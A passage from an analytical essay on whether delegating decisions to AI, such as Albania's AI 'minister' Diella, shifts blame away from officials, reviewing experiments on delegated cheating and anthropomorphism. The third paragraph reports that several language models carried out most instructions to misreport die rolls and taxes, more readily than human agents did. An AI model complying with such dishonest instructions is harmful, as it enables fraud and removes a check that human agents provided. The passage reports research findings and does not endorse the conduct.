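In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the shares among those who did were nearly the same. People who would not report a false number themselves, or write a rule for doing so, were often willing to turn a dial and let the machine cheat. An official who would never write "reject this firm" might similarly adjust a setting called "supplier reliability" until the firm lost.

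The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked human and machine agents to cheat on die rolls about equally often. In a later tax experiment, participants intended their human agents to declare 85% of their income and their machine agents 83%, a small difference that could still be expensive across a whole country.

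Human agents fully carried out between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each instruction, but a corrupt official would have no reason to add one. Replacing a human evaluation committee with software could therefore remove the people most likely to refuse an improper order, whether or not the software has a title.

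*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports related behaviour in a game where people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer, and those who did gave the stranger less than the others gave. Using ChatGPT may have made them feel less guilty, or people who were already less generous may have been more likely to choose it.

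Some evidence is reassuring. Participants in the German puzzle experiment chose the algorithm somewhat more often than others chose the human delegate, 56% against 46%, but chance could easily explain the difference. Their choice depended on how well they thought they had solved the puzzles themselves, so they were not deliberately using the algorithm to avoid blame. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Their third study tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch benefits affair became a major scandal, when officials may have been unusually careful.

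Evidence from real decisions is rarer. Ozer and colleagues describe research by Alex Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where an algorithm advises judges. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. If so, the judges may be wrong, because the Americans in the drunk-driving experiments gave the judge no credit for following an algorithm.

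The third version of the dilution claim can therefore be true even if the second is false. Officials may rely on an AI minister because they think it will protect them from blame, and discover that it does not only after a scandal, when the firms have already lost their contracts.

### Names, faces and titles

All of this evidence is about using AI, and none of it compares the same system with and without a public office. A few experiments have varied how human the system seems, which is the closest they come to testing the effect of Diella's name, face and title.

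Bigman and colleagues gave 737 people one of two descriptions of the same recruitment algorithm. In one it was a mathematical tool, and in the other it was "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own. People who read the human-like description were more likely to see prejudice in the algorithm, but outrage was 52 out of 100 in both groups. The researchers think people's tendency to trust and forgive machines that seem human offset the effect of seeing more prejudice. The algorithm was called SigmaEvalu8 in both descriptions, so the experiment did not test the effect of giving it a name. The researchers also measured outrage at the discrimination without asking participants who was responsible.

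In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people on average judged a named AI agent to be less immoral than human agents. In an earlier experiment, their opinion of a chatbot had fallen further than their opinion of a human. The researchers suggest the name as one possible reason for the difference, but this is only a guess because the two experiments also differed in other ways. *Who is responsible?* cites an experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when the researchers had presented the robot as autonomous.

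Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face, and expected that a more human-like one could change the results considerably. Diella has all three and appears in a national costume. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but says researchers still need to study the effects of such framing in controlled research.

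Research on human officials offers a closer parallel to giving an AI a title. In *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance*, Bertelli and Van Ryzin asked Americans about failures in federal programmes such as small business loans. Bad results made people less willing to vote for a politician, but less so if they knew of a particular administrator who handled the programme. An AI minister might serve as such an administrator, especially for voters who have seen Diella on television but have never heard of AKSHI. But people may not accept that software can take the blame, and Rama has made this harder to accept by insisting that Diella does not make decisions.

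The title could reduce the blame on people by making the system seem more autonomous, which would shift responsibility towards it. It is equally plausible that the title would increase the blame, by reminding voters of the prime minister who invented it and making any official who defers to the system look negligent. The evidence does not establish that Diella's title protects Rama, or that it cannot.

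The missing experiment would be easy to run. Albanians would read about a firm that lost a tender because of a faulty score. One group would read that the score came from "a computer program", a second that it came from "Diella", a third would also see Diella's face, and a fourth would read about "Minister Diella". Participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) ranked a user, a developer and an AI system by responsibility, and the examples included a city government's use of AI. The Albanian version would need to add the official who signed the rejection, the head of AKSHI and the Prime Minister to that list. It would need about 400 people in each group to detect a small effect reliably.
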